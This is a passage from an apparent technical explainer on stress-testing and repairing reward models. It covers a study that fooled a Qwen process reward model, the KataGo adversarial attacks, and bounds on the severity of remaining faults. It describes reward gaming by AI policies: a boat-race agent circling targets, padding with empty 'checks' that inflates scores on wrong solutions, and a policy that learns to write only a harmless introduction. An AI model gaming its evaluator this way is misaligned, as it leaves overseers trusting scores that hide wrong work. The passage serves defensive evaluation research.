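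MCVL can't help if the reward was wrong from the start. The researchers give the example of the boat race, where the agent has no reason to reject an experience that leads it to circle the targets once the reward model has learned that they are worth points. MCVL is therefore suited to a reward that is sound in familiar situations but fails in new ones.

### Confirming that the repair worked

To confirm a repair, engineers should first repeat the test that found the fault. If the reference-plan test traced the fault to the evaluator, the repaired evaluator should now score the better plan above the one the planner chose. They should then run the test on cases that weren't used in the repair, because an evaluator can learn to rank a few known pairs correctly without improving on others. Finally, they should optimize against the repaired score again, with a larger search budget or a newly trained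 adversary. The ring-trained version of KataGo would have passed a test against the original adversary but failed one against a newly trained adversary.

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) followed this procedure with the Qwen process reward model. They edited correct solutions to GSM8K problems so that the final answer was wrong, and looked for edits that raised the score. They searched five types of edit at five sizes and kept the most damaging example from each of the 25 combinations. In a test on 107 solutions, the search found 44 successful edits when a solution's score was the average of its step scores.

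Nearly all of them worked by padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an edit adds m steps with an average of u, the overall average rises by

(u − r)·m/(k + m)

If four steps average 0.70, adding four empty "checks" that average 0.95 raises the average to 0.825. Taking the minimum score instead is a simple repair, because added steps can't raise it. With the minimum, the search found only one successful edit. But the minimum has its own weakness. When the policy was trained on Qwen's scores under this rule, it learned to write only a harmless introduction.

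Shihab and Afrin also retrained the model on 20 successful edits from one half of the problems, then ran new attacks on it using the other half.

| On 54 new problems | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a successful edit | 14.8% | 3.7–7.4% |
| Largest rise in score | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one | 88.4% | 91.5–93.5% |

The ranges cover three repeats of the repair. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing, so the attack examples were responsible for the improvement. Randomly chosen attacks worked as well as those from the more elaborate search. But the largest remaining rise was more than half its original size. Every edit used in the repair was also padding, so the result doesn't show whether the model would resist other kinds of attack.

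Shihab and Afrin prove that knowing what percentage of the listed kinds of attack a team has tested and repaired can put a limit on the average severity of the remaining faults, but not on the severity of the worst one. In a simulation with 576 kinds of attack of known severity, they repaired 96%, and the worst remaining attack was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. Even the limit on the average requires proof that each repaired kind is harmless, and a search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that.

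To limit the worst case, a team also has to know how close every possible attack is to one it has tested. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, no attack is further than r from a tested one, and all tested attacks have a severity of at most ε, then the worst possible severity is

ε + L·r

Shihab and Afrin tried the formula with rough measured values, ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46. With r = 1, the limit was 0.48, which is higher than the value for the worst attack they had found before any repair (0.294). The limit became useful only once they had tested all 25 combinations, and even then it covered only attacks of those types. No list of ring positions would have included the gift attack on KataGo.

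If the team tests 54 new problems chosen at random and none shows the fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 5.4% of similar problems. This bound is little help against an optimizer that seeks out the exceptions, so the team should also record how much computing the renewed attack used and at which search budgets it failed. After nine rounds of retraining, for example, the Go program searched 512 positions per move and still lost most games to an adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing as the program. Searching 4,096 positions per move was enough to resist that adversary, but even 65,536 were not enough against one trained with 26% as much computing as the program.
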